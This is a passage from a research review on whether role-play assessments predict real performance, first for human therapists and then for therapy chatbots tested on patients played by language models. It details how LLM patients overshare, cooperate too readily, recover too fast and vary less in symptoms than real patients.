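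Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Sometimes best to break the rules* (2013) describes training in motivational interviewing that produced gains in sessions with an actor, but these had faded four months later with real clients. Either the delay or the switch from an actor to real clients could explain the difference.

### Did the role-play score predict who got better?

In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024) followed therapists and their patients at two outpatient clinics in Stockholm. Before recruiting patients, each of 29 therapists held a 45-minute session with a standardised patient. Four psychology students took turns playing the patient, a woman or man with panic disorder and depression, using written instructions that included replies to things the therapist might do. Separate experts scored the videos on a competence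 scale from 0 to 72 with a pass mark of 36. The therapists averaged 40.5, and 22 of the 29 passed.

Twenty-three of the therapists then treated 85 real patients, who had a median of 18.5 sessions. The patients' average score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire fell from 14.6 to 8.8, and 54% improved reliably on the measure for their main diagnosis. But the therapist's role-play score did not predict how much a patient improved.

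This is weak evidence that role-play scores are useless. The therapists averaged only 3.7 patients each, and Bergvall and colleagues say the study was too small to detect or rule out an association reliably. The standardised patient had panic disorder, which was the main diagnosis of only 11 of the 85 real patients. Differences between therapists accounted for only 1% to 19% of the variation in patients' questionnaire scores, with wide margins of error, so even a perfect measure of skill may have had little to predict. Experts' ratings of adherence in a real session didn't predict improvement either, so the role-play may not be the only problem.

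Measures of therapists taken before treatment can sometimes predict how much their clients improve. In *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status*, researchers selected 23 therapists by their interpersonal skills and by whether they had training. Each therapist saw two student clients for seven sessions. The clients of the more skilled therapists improved more and faster, while training made a negligible difference. The effect of skill was easier to find here than in Stockholm because the researchers chose therapists with high and low skill, whereas nearly all the Stockholm therapists were licensed psychologists with similar training.

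### What role-play is good for

Role-play holds the patient's difficulty constant, and the 2011 findings show why that matters. If one therapist's clients have already decided to stop drinking and another's were sent by a court, ratings of their real sessions could differ even if the two therapists are equally skilled. Kühne, Heinze and Weck (2020), in *Standardized patients in psychotherapy training and clinical supervision*, note that a reliable rating from real patients takes several sessions, because patients differ so much.

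Kühne and colleagues place role-play on the medical educator George Miller's four-level scheme for assessing clinicians. Written tests cover the two lower levels, knowing facts and knowing how to apply them. Role-play covers the third, showing the skill, and ratings of real treatment cover the fourth, using it in practice. The upper levels are closer to real care, and the lower ones are easier to standardise. Fairburn and Cooper favoured role-play for examining therapists, but they also held that rating real treatment sessions is the only direct way to assess the quality of therapy. Therapists may not always use the skills they have, so a role-play is better evidence of what a therapist can do than of what patients usually receive.

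Some skills also need more time than a role-play allows. *The concise measurement of clinical communication skills* gives two examples, working out what keeps a particular patient's problems going and repairing the relationship after it has gone wrong. A role-play can be set in the fourth session of a treatment, as Bergvall and colleagues' was, but the therapist and patient still have no history together.

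### From therapists to chatbots

A correlation such as 0.27 describes how well role-play sorts 91 people of differing skill, so it doesn't apply to a single chatbot. To get an equivalent figure, researchers would have to test many chatbots, or many versions of one, with both simulated and real patients.

One finding that does transfer is that a session's rating depends on both the patient and whoever is treating them. Testers can make simulated patients too easy to treat by writing personas with only the condition the chatbot treats, whereas 92% of patients in the Stockholm clinics had more than one psychiatric diagnosis. Like Schmidgall and colleagues' AI interviewer, the simulated tests of trainees and vets detected large improvements better than they predicted scores in practice.

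Some of these causes apply less to software. A vet who knows that the caller is an actor may try harder than usual. A chatbot has no reputation to protect, but even with the same instructions it might respond differently to simulated patients if they write in ways that real ones don't. Its skill doesn't fade in the months after training, but the developer can replace the underlying model overnight, and the old ratings then apply to a different product. Testers can also reduce noise by averaging a chatbot's results over 500 role-plays, far more than they could ask a therapist to do.

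Role-play could also be a less reliable test for chatbots than these results for humans suggest. The Stockholm therapists had on average more than two years' experience of delivering the treatment, and the vets had been talking to farmers for years. Even so, the vets scored about a point lower on two of the scales with real clients than with role-players. A new chatbot may have no such experience, and it may make mistakes that a human examiner wouldn't expect.

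In all these role-plays, a person played the patient. A student or an actor can misunderstand a question, get bored or take offence without being told to. The studies of human therapists provide no evidence on whether a language model playing the patient would do the same.

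## How do patients played by language models behave differently in conversation?

A language model playing a patient has a script, but its training also gives it a strong tendency to be clear, polite and helpful, and few depressed people write that way to a chatbot.

### How researchers build an LLM patient

Most LLM patients consist of an ordinary chat model and a long set of instructions. *PATIENT-Ψ* (2024), a simulator for training therapists in cognitive behavioural therapy, is a typical example. Its developers instruct the model to imagine that it is a named patient who has been in therapy for several weeks. They describe the patient with a diagram like those therapists draw, linking beliefs, thoughts, emotions and behaviour, and add one of six conversational styles. They also instruct the model to use hesitations and pauses, avoid mentioning the diagram, and reveal deeper concerns gradually.

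*PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents a patient simulator for medical consultations in general. UCSF Radiology's *AI-Generated Patient Interactions for Medical Training* describes the simulator's four adjustable features: the patient's personality, command of the language, recall of their medical history and level of confusion. Together they give 37 kinds of patient.

Each time the tool under test sends a message, a program gives the model its instructions, including the full persona, along with the whole conversation so far, and the model writes the next reply. A real patient may hold something back out of shame, or because they haven't yet found words for it, but an LLM patient holds back only if the instruction to go slowly affects the reply more than the page of detail in the persona. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging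 Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing and too little variety as the two most common problems with LLM patients.

### Why a helpful model makes an easy patient

After a language model has learned from text by all kinds of writers, developers train it further to be an assistant that gives complete, well-organised and polite answers. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the effects of this further training persist when the model plays the user. The instructions to the model asked for short messages, occasional typos and information spread over several turns.

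In one test, GPT-4o played a user who asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o offered an answer about 61% of the time, although someone who knew the answer would not have asked. In another test, the assistant suggested doing something else, and GPT-4o dropped its original request about 29% of the time. It also rarely ended a conversation at the point where the real user had stopped. A program that detects AI-written text rated real users' messages 90% likely to be written by a human on average, and GPT-4o's messages 3%.

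A simulated therapy patient that slipped into the assistant's role would start to counsel itself. Mental health professionals noticed something like this when Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) showed them simulated depressed patients for *PSI-Bench*. They described the less realistic patients as too articulate and self-reflective, and quick to propose their own coping strategies.

There is some direct evidence that assistant training causes these differences. Naous and colleagues built better simulated users from a model before assistant training than from the same model after it. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a small preliminary test on writing tasks. Hoang and colleagues add that safety training makes models reluctant to imitate depressive speech. This may be one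 reason why Kuhlmeier and colleagues' simulated patients never mentioned suicidal thoughts, though nobody has tested it.

Naous and colleagues also found that better assistants made worse simulated users, but this may not hold for newer models. Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks. They had a language model describe how each user behaved, grouped similar descriptions, and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups, with 0 meaning no difference. On the coding tasks, two sets of real users differed by 0.028. The worst simulator scored 0.61. The closest simulators, which included two of the most capable models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4), scored about 0.25, which is still about nine times the difference between the two sets of real users.

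### Which way each difference pushes the score

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison of simulated and real chatbot users in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They took about 1,000 real conversations, 62 of them on mental health, and summarised what each user was trying to do. Seven simulators then attempted the same tasks with a chatbot. The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations on eight features, including what users revealed about themselves, how they reacted to the chatbot, and how they wrote.

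**Early and full disclosure.** Simulated users revealed more about their relationships, past and plans than real users did. Liu and colleagues measured the difference as the share of labels that would have to change for the two groups to match. It was 50% to 58% for three chat models given no persona beyond "a human user", and 78% to 92% when the researchers wrote a persona to suit each task. Therapy tests use far longer personas, which may well make the oversharing worse.

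Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, collected 2,124 conversations between people and AI assistants on planning tasks such as trips and recipes, and 1,856 in which a language model played the user. The timing of requests also differed. The people mostly worked step by step, while the simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts.

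When a simulated patient volunteers information, the chatbot scores higher on any skill that involves finding things out. A chatbot that asks one vague question and gets back the patient's sleep, job and family history looks like a good interviewer. Assessment of mood, the highest-scoring component in the study by Kuhlmeier and colleagues, is the kind of skill whose score would rise. The exception is a sensitive fact that the simulated patient never mentions, as happened with suicidal thoughts in that study.

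**Language models write more than the people they imitate.** Real users in Liu and colleagues' data wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the chat models playing them wrote between 309 and 2,102. In customer-service conversations, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Longer messages probably raise a therapy tool's empathy ratings, because a feeling described in a paragraph is easier to reflect than one hidden in "tired, dunno". They could occasionally lower a score if the tool misses an important detail in the middle of a long message.

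Patients played by language models used to make clearly fewer grammar errors than real users, but the difference is shrinking. On a grammar checker's error rate, real users scored 9.2, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 scored between 2 and 3. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 9.9 with the plain persona and 6.5 with the detailed one. Where simulated patients still write more cleanly, they can make the tool look better than it would with real patients. *The Medium is the Message* reports that non-clinical changes to patients' messages made language models' clinical decisions less accurate, both in conversation and in single messages. According to Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*, the changes included typos, informal grammar, extra white space and dramatic language, and were tested across more than 6,700 clinical scenarios. These tests covered treatment advice, so how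 much spelling affects a therapy chatbot is unknown.

Simulated users gave the chatbot much more positive feedback than real users did, and they expressed joy more often. By the same measure as for disclosure, the difference in feedback was between 25% and 45% for the chat models. Positive feedback can raise the chatbot's score in two ways. The chatbot never has to recover after a patient calls its advice useless, and a clinician who reads "thank you, that really helps" at the end of a transcript may credit it with good rapport. Liu and colleagues didn't test the second effect, but the thanks are the only sign of the patient's reaction that the clinician sees.

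Patients played by language models put up little resistance. In Naous and colleagues' tests, some simulated users gave up their request as soon as the assistant suggested another. A therapy chatbot has to redirect patients in a similar way to return to the treatment plan, so an agreeable patient inflates its scores for keeping to the plan and agreeing on activities. Kuhlmeier and colleagues suspected this of their own simulated patients.

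An easy patient occasionally lowers the chatbot's score, because a patient without doubts gives it no opportunity to show that it can handle doubt. The motivated real clients in the study by Decker and colleagues may have lowered human therapists' scores in the same way. A cooperative patient can lower scores on a scale that rewards the use of a technique, but raises them on one that rewards getting through the session.

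### Depressed patients who recover by the fourth message

Hoang and colleagues studied simulated depression. They ran seven language models in each of two patient simulators, PATIENT-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, for a total of 14 combinations. Roleplay-doh turns experts' feedback into written principles and checks each reply against them. Each combination played patients whose profiles came from existing conversations between people, and talked for up to 16 turns with a language model acting as the counsellor.

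The researchers then compared the simulated conversations with the human ones. They measured the length of each message and, for each whole conversation, the range of vocabulary and the use of words linked to depression, such as "always" and "never", words for hopelessness, and hesitations like "um". They also tracked how mood and progress changed from turn to turn across the whole group of patients. A language model sorted each message into one of three stages that psychotherapy researchers use: "problem" (stuck and distressed), "transition" (beginning to reflect) and "change" (seeing things differently), with a further label for small talk.

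| What the researchers measured | People | LLM patients |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15 to 28 |
| Progress through the stages | Over 40% still in "problem" throughout the 16 turns | A rapid shift out of "problem" by about turn 3 |
| Patients with a neutral mood at a given turn | 30% to 50% | Almost none after the first turn |
| Messages with a word linked to depression | 34% | 50% to 93% |
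| Such words per 1,000 | 24 | 6 to 22 |

The last two rows show that simulated patients express signs of depression more often than people do, but spread them more thinly through long messages. The range of vocabulary also varied much less among simulated patients than among people.

The speed of recovery matters most for testing a therapy tool. Simulated patients' messages began negative and were turning positive by about the fourth. This changed little when Hoang and colleagues replaced the counsellor with a different model trained on therapists' preferences. If patients cheer up this fast with either counsellor, their improvement is weak evidence that the treatment worked. A study that asks LLM patients to fill in a depression questionnaire after the session would be especially likely to overstate the benefit.

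For privacy reasons, however, Hoang and colleagues took the human conversations in *PSI-Bench* from a published collection of crowd-sourced and acted dialogues, not from patients in treatment. The benchmark therefore compares one kind of simulated patient with another. Of the 1,398 conversations they used, 923 were text chats in which one crowd worker sought help from another, 308 were counselling transcripts and 167 were transcripts of motivational interviewing.

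Some of its findings should hold for real patients. A person typing to a chatbot is unlikely to average 64 words a message, let alone 319. The 18-word average is less certain for therapy in general, because about two-thirds of the conversations were typed and people may say much more to a therapist in person. The slow progress of the human patients is harder to interpret. Crowd workers may have described a passing low mood, and an actor may have followed a story in which the patient improves on schedule. Severely depressed patients might improve more slowly than either, so the true gap could be wider than the measured one, but this is a guess without data from real sessions.

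The researchers also compared their measures with the judgements of 20 professionals, including psychologists, counsellors and social workers. Each saw pairs of simulated conversations based on the same patient and chose the more realistic one. The majority choice matched the benchmark's ranking in about 92% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82.

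This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers used only pairs at least four places apart in the ranking, which are easier to tell apart. The professionals saw just the first three patient messages of each conversation, so they could not confirm the findings about progress over 16 turns. They also had one of the human conversations as a guide, which the instructions called real, so their task was close to the benchmark's own task of measuring similarity to those conversations. Even so, individual professionals agreed with each other only moderately (0.43 on a related scale). The study supports using *PSI-Bench* to rank very different simulators by how closely they resemble human role-players. It does not show whether a high-ranking simulator also resembles a patient in a clinic.

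### The same symptoms in a different voice

*The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,053 conversations between real patients and a chatbot in another part of medicine. Most of the team work at Verily Health, which has its own health assistant. Developers often test such tools on cooperative, articulate simulated patients, but the real patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion.

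The team then built a simulator with four separate parts. One holds the clinical content (what is wrong with the patient), and the others control the patient's emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style. A tester can therefore keep the illness fixed and change only how the patient talks about it. This is difficult with a single written persona, which describes the symptoms and the manner together.

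Fifteen people then tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time. Guessing would give 50% if half the conversations were simulated. This is a much better result than in the study by Kuhlmeier and colleagues, and it shows that LLM patients don't have to sound artificial. But the real conversations were about symptoms and whether to seek care. A person asking about chest pain has less reason to avoid the subject or argue with the chatbot's suggestions than a depressed person in therapy.

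The researchers next tested four language models on triage, which means judging how urgently someone needs care. They used five distinct personae and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians. Communication style could significantly change the triage result.

*BayesBench* (2026) helps explain why. It split each of 100 triage cases into five to eight pieces, and a simulated patient revealed one piece per turn in an anxious, dismissive or accurate manner. The patient's manner didn't change the correct urgency. The tested models could identify the manner but didn't reliably correct for it, and several did better when the question included the inferred manner. A model that takes a dismissive patient's account at face value will underestimate the danger, even if it has identified the patient as dismissive.

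If a test uses only one style of patient, whether it overstates or understates a chatbot's accuracy depends on which style is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot judges urgency correctly for 90% of calm, articulate patients and 70% of anxious or terse ones. A test with only calm, articulate patients would put its accuracy at 90%. If six in ten real users are anxious or terse, its real accuracy is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70, or 78%. To correct the figure, the tester needs to know the accuracy for each style and how common each style is among the people who will use the tool. Conversations like those that Matos and colleagues analysed can show how common each style is, but a simulator can't.

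### Making LLM patients more lifelike

One remedy is to train a model on what users write. Naous and colleagues used 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT to train a small model, UserLM-8b, to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. UserLM-8b kept to its original request 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, and the AI detector rated its messages as 80% likely to be human. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, it resembled real users more closely than the chat models did on most measures. But some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data, which gave it an advantage.

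The choice of model to play the user can have a large effect on a tool's score. GPT-4o, acting as the assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks, scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Greater realism does not explain all of the 17-point drop, because UserLM-8b often added demands that were not in the original task, such as a ban on certain standard functions. The clinical equivalent would be a simulated patient inventing a symptom, which can change the correct diagnosis.

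Clinical tests also need cases with definite facts, because otherwise a tester can't mark a diagnosis as right or wrong. This method is poorly suited to that. Naous and colleagues gave their model only a general goal, because a simulator with every detail in its instructions tends to repeat them word for word. Training on patients' own words would help simulators speak more like patients, but therapy transcripts are private and hard to obtain.

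Other researchers add software around the model. *EmoPatient* (2026), a simulator for practising conversations about serious illness, sends the model signals about how intense the patient's emotion is and how well the patient is controlling it, so that the mood can shift during the conversation. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation* points out that two earlier simulators, which track emotion or hidden states, don't explicitly model how a patient's willingness to disclose changes as trust grows. Schmidgall and colleagues' simulator comes closer, updating the patient's candour after each of the interviewer's messages. The design of this software can matter more than the choice of model. In *PSI-Bench*, when both used the same model, PATIENT-Ψ came closer to the human conversations than Roleplay-doh in six of seven cases, and the two were almost level in the seventh. The best combination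 of software and model scored only 62 out of 100 for similarity.

Testers can also combine several simulators. Mehri and colleagues found that two simulators with complementary behaviour matched real users better together than either did alone. They tested this on coding and writing tasks, where they could compare the combination with thousands of real conversations.

Instructing a model to behave less like an assistant is the easiest approach but the least reliable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* describes a trial on 50 customer-service tasks in which the researchers rewrote the model's instructions to reflect the differences they had found between simulated and real people. Some features of the model's behavior became more realistic, but its overall similarity to real people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

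## Do patients played by language models differ from one another as real patients do?

A tester who runs a chatbot with 48 LLM patients wants 48 different patients. If they all have much the same symptoms, the chatbot has in effect been tested on one patient 48 times, however lifelike each conversation is. Hoang and colleagues found that LLM patients vary less than people in vocabulary, and their symptoms vary less too. *The Average Patient* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and Simon Fraser University had 17 language models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients and compared the answers with those of real people.

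### Why two people with the same score can be different patients

Their main questionnaire was the PHQ-9, the depression scale that Kuhlmeier and colleagues used to check their personas. Respondents rate how often nine problems have bothered them over the past two weeks: loss of interest, low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, changed appetite, feeling bad about oneself, trouble concentrating, slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Each answer scores 0 (not at all), 1 (several days), 2 (more than half the days) or 3 (nearly every day). A total of 5 to 9 counts as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 to 27 as severe.

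The nine questions can be answered in 27,876 ways that add up to 15, and real patients give many of these combinations. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* cites a study of 3,703 people diagnosed with major depression that found 1,030 different symptom profiles. The most common profile accounted for only 1.8% of the patients.

Suppose two real patients both score 15. One answers 3,3,3,3,3,0,0,0,0, so she has lost interest in things, feels low, sleeps badly, is tired and has a changed appetite nearly every day, but has none of the other problems. The other answers 0,0,0,0,3,3,3,3,3. He sleeps well and has energy, but he thinks badly of himself, can't concentrate and thinks about death nearly every day. Their item-by-item differences add up to 24 points, the most possible for two people scoring 15. Suppose two LLM patients answer 2,2,2,2,2,2,1,1,1 and 2,2,2,2,1,2,2,1,1.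 They also both score 15, but their differences add up to only 2 points.

The first pair is an extreme case. In the survey data, two real people with the same total between 15 and 24 differed by about 7 points on average, while two forms from the same model differed by 0.8 to 2.4 points, depending on the model.

The researchers compared people and models with the same total score to separate which symptoms a patient has from how ill the patient is. A group with totals from 5 to 25 would look varied even if everyone had the same mix of symptoms at different strengths, while people who all scored 27, the maximum, could not differ. Matching totals also keeps a model from looking unrealistic just because its scores are too high overall.

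### How much a persona can make patients differ

The researchers start from a limit that applies to any simulator. All a model knows about its patient is what the persona contains, so two LLM patients can differ only because their personas differ or because the model's answers are partly random. In symbols:

H(X) ≤ I(Π; X) + Σ H(Xₖ | Π)

X is the completed questionnaire, Xₖ is the answer to question k, and Π is the persona. H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. I measures how much information from the persona reaches the answers. The sum is the total randomness left in the individual answers once the persona is fixed.

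The inequality holds because the entropy of the whole form equals the information it shares with the persona plus the entropy that remains once the persona is known. That remaining entropy can't exceed the sum of the separate answers' entropies given the persona, because seeing one answer never makes the next harder to predict on average.

Naming one of four severities in a persona adds at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of variety. The rest has to come from randomness in single answers, which is low in the models. The researchers estimated it at 0.29 to 0.73 bits per question for the models and 1.15 to 1.51 for real people with the same total scores. Over nine questions, the least random model produces 9 × 0.29 = 2.6 bits, or about 6 equally likely forms per persona. The most random model produces 97, and real people produce between 1,300 and 12,500. Using all four severities multiplies a model's number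 of forms by at most four. All these estimates are somewhat low because they rest on 50 forms at each severity, but the researchers treated the human answers the same way.

With longer personas, simulated patients can differ more from one another, but only if the model uses the additional information. The researchers gave the models 400 client intake forms from CACTUS, an existing set of simulated counselling clients. The forms contained up to 8.6 bits of information, enough for every client to answer differently. Real people with the same totals gave different answer patterns 97% to 98% of the time, but the models did so for only 43% to 68% of the clients. By the same measure, the 48 personas of Kuhlmeier and colleagues contained up to 5.6 bits, but the clinicians found most of those patients easy.

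### The average-patient hypothesis

The information limit allows a model to repeat answers but doesn't predict which ones it will repeat. The researchers hypothesize that it answers each question at the level typical of the condition and severity in the persona. All nine PHQ-9 questions are about core symptoms of depression, so a "mild" patient should answer 1 to nearly everything, a "moderate" one 2 and a "severe" one 3.

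Formally, the model gives the typical answer to each question with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. If ε were 0.05, the model would give the typical answer to all nine questions at least 55% of the time (1 − 9 × 0.05). The total scores of two such patients would differ by at most 2.7 points on average (2 × 3 × 9 × 0.05, where 3 is the largest possible difference on one question).

The hypothesis predicts totals near 9 for mild depression, 18 for moderate and 27 for severe. The models' median totals were 12, 17 and 25, so patients described as mildly depressed usually scored in the moderate band, and those described as moderately depressed usually scored in the moderately severe band.

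The researchers asked ten of the models one question at a time and recorded the probability of each reply. The most likely answer matched the stated severity for 63% to 85% of questions, compared with 48% to 56% for real people with the same totals. The hypothesis is a useful approximation, though it fails to predict the totals for mild patients and many single answers. It also correctly predicts that models will leave out symptoms that are unusual for a condition. On a questionnaire about physical symptoms, models reported fainting spells in 21% of forms, while 76% of real people with the same totals reported them.

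### What the 17 models answered

Each model completed each questionnaire 50 times in each of nine conditions. In one condition it answered as an ordinary adult, and in the other eight it played a patient at one of four severities, with or without a warning that questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration. The human answers to the PHQ-9 came from 41,714 adults in NHANES, a US government health survey. The table shows forms with totals from 15 to 24.

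| PHQ-9 forms with totals of 15 to 24 | Real people | 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of "not at all" | 10% to 15% | 0% to 4.5% |
| Forms reporting all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts | 47% to 60% | 99% to 100% |
| Average difference between two forms with the same total | 7 to 8 points | 0.8 to 2.4 points |

Real people tend to have some symptoms badly and others not at all, while the models spread the same total score thinly across all the symptoms. The researchers used eight questionnaires, on problems that included anxiety, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and eating disorders, and found less variation in the models on every one where they had enough data to measure it. The models varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same totals. The smallest differences were on a six-question scale for post-traumatic stress, and the largest was GPT-5.2's on the PHQ-9.

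The models varied 3.2 to 8.2 times less than one of the human samples, 2,359 older adults with depression in rural China. This sample may be a fairer comparison than a health survey, since most survey respondents are not patients. The depressed adults were also less likely than survey respondents with the same total scores to report all nine symptoms (2.5% against 5.0%).

A more serious objection is that giving a model the same one-line persona 50 times is like asking one person 50 times, so the answers should be similar. The researchers therefore also compared answers from different personas, using the CACTUS clients and the 12 clinician-validated depression personas from *TalkDep* (2025). The TalkDep personas are 300 to 580 words long and include a life history, a communication style and four key symptoms with their severity. The answers from all 17 models were still 1.6 to 4.8 times less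 varied than those of real people. This range is the fairer measure for a test that uses a different persona in every session.

To be realistic, simulated patients need plausible combinations of symptoms as well as enough variation. Among real people with the same total score, those who sleep badly also tend to be tired, and the models barely reproduced this link. The researchers scored how closely the links between symptoms matched those in the survey, with 1 as a perfect match. The models scored 0.13 to 0.61, while samples of real people of the same size scored 0.53 to 0.77. Adding random noise until the simulated patients varied as much as real people made the match worse, lowering the models' scores to between 0.01 and 0.12.

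### Compared with people who fake an illness

Perhaps anyone who imitates a patient exaggerates the symptoms. Psychologists who study faking ask healthy people to pretend to be ill, and the researchers found one such study with public data. In it, three groups of university students completed a 20-question scale for post-traumatic stress: 69 had been injured, 46 were uninjured and answered honestly, and 39 were uninjured and were asked to fake an injury to get a tuition discount.

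People faking the injury answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals, a difference that chance could explain. Models playing an injured student gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often. When instructed to fake the injury instead, 15 of the 17 models raised their totals and gave more "extremely" answers, which the human fakers did not do.

This is one small study, and the students filled in a form rather than keeping up a conversation. Still, it suggests that people who improvise an illness leave out symptoms about as often as people who have one, which is mildly encouraging for tests in which volunteers play the patients.

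### Audits of whole simulated populations

Other researchers have asked whether a large group of LLM patients includes a realistic proportion of ill people. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) gave four inexpensive models 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. He collected 28,800 sets of answers to the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts, and compared the scores with those in NHANES.

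The simulated patients' average depression score was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group with a usable benchmark. Among the cisgender personas, which Keough used for the main comparison, 18.2% scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of US adults. About one adult in 170 scores 20 or above, which counts as severe, but none of the 14,400 answers from cisgender personas did. More than half of those answers scored between 5 and 9, compared with only 15% of adults. The individual cases still looked sound, as only 2.7% of the simulated patients with elevated scores broke the rule that depression must include low mood or loss of interest, against 10.4% expected by chance.

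The simulation also got differences between groups wrong. The gap between people with low and high incomes more than doubled, from 2.0 points in the population to 4.8 in the simulation, while the small gap between Black and White adults disappeared. A tester who used these simulated patients to check whether a tool works equally well for everyone would be relying on the models' inaccurate portrayals of those groups.

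The choice of comparison group may explain part of the excess. Depression scores in the US have risen since the survey years Keough used, and using 2021 to 2023 data reduces the smallest excess from 2.75 to 1.83 points. The prompt also described a clinical screening, where people score higher than in a household survey. Roughly half the excess remained in a comparison with ordinary primary-care patients. Keough makes no claim about variation between patients, because repeated answers to one description can't show how much people differ.

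He did find that a third of patients changed severity category when the same model answered the same prompt again. This is compatible with the uniformity in *The Average Patient*, because the two scores differed by less than 2 points on average, but so many patients scored near a threshold that a small change often moved them across it.

*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with five published cases that had questionnaire scores. All six models overstated the patients' illness, by 0.7 to 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and repeated runs barely differed. The models distinguished the cases by how strictly they dieted, but gave maximum scores for dissatisfaction with body and weight whatever the severity, so moderate cases were missing. Longer conversations made the error worse.

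The average-patient hypothesis can explain why one audit found no severe cases and the other found too many. Keough's personas described ordinary demographic groups and the models gave middling answers, while the eating disorder personas described an illness and the models gave its textbook form. *The Average Patient* also describes an audit by Shen and Han (2026) of four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered the depression and anxiety questionnaires very consistently, but most of the PHQ-9 questions did not work as they do with real respondents.

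### What a test with uniform patients misses

To see how uniform patients affect a test, the researchers built a simple assessment agent that asked one fixed question for each PHQ-9 symptom. A language model then scored the transcript. The researchers gave some simulated patients only a severity level. They gave others a real person's nine PHQ-9 answers from NHANES as private background, with instructions to talk naturally and not recite them.

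Patients with a real profile lacked, on average, 18.8% of the eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts. The agent was right about whether a symptom was present 96% to 98% of the time. An agent that ignored the conversation and reported every symptom for every patient would have been right 81% of the time, so the test could distinguish a good agent from a useless one. Among the severity-only patients, the agent recorded at most 0.3% of symptoms as absent, so an agent that always reported every symptom would produce almost the same results.

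Therapy chatbots could benefit in the same way. A chatbot that gives everyone advice about sleep would rarely be wrong with simulated patients who differ only in severity, because nearly all of them sleep badly.

The error was the opposite for severity. The agent put 42% to 61% of the real-profile patients in the correct PHQ-9 band, depending on the model that played them, but only 20% to 26% of the severity-only patients. It rated nearly all the mild, moderate and moderately severe patients as too severe, so it was right only about the severe ones, who made up a quarter of the group.

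The agent may well have understood these patients correctly. Either the models overstated the severity in the persona, or they read a phrase like "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually requires a total score of 10 or more. The researchers tested the second explanation by removing the severity word and describing only how the patient's daily life was affected. Two models still scored above the mild range on 94% to 98% of forms.

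Five graduate students without clinical training also rated 64 of the transcripts. They placed 35% of the severity-only patients and 56% of the real-profile patients in the correct band, close to the model's results. The errors therefore came mostly from what the simulated patients said, and an agent scored against the stated severity would lose marks for the simulator's mistake.

Detailed personas did better. The agent ranked the TalkDep patients by severity accurately, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95, but placed only 22% to 62% of them in the severity band named in their persona. Personas like these may be good enough for testing only whether a tool can tell a more depressed patient from a less depressed one.

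### Which remedies work

The researchers tried several ways to get more variety from seven of the models. The table gives the median variation across models as a percentage of the variation among real people with the same totals.

| What the model received | Variation | "Not at all" answers | Totals in the intended band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line naming the severity | 16% | 0.0% | 39% |
| The same, with a reminder that people differ | 29% | 0.1% | 48% |
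| The same, with a short biography | 23% | 0.0% | 47% |
| A target total and no severity word | 35% | 0.2% | 68% |
| Five real people's answer sheets | 48% | 0.5% | 83% |
| TalkDep personas | 41% | 0.0% | not applicable |
| CACTUS intake forms | 39% | 1.1% | not applicable |
| Real people | 100% | 9.9% | not applicable |

A biography adds plenty of information, but hardly any of it affects which symptoms the patient reports. The real answer sheets helped most because they describe symptoms. Even so, the models almost never answered "not at all".

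Larger models did not produce more varied patients. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the average difference between two patients fell from 2.3 points for the smallest model to 0.9 for the largest. None of the 52 combinations of model and prompt that the researchers compared produced more than 57% of the variation among real patients.

Letting a model reason before it answers improved its total scores but not its mix of symptoms. GPT-5-mini placed 52% of its totals in the intended band without reasoning and at least 98% with it, but it still reported all nine symptoms in 88% to 93% of the forms with totals of 15 to 24. These patients would pass a check on total scores like the one Kuhlmeier and colleagues ran on their personas. The tests covered models up to GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models have appeared since, but nothing in these comparisons suggests that greater capability alone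 would solve the problem.

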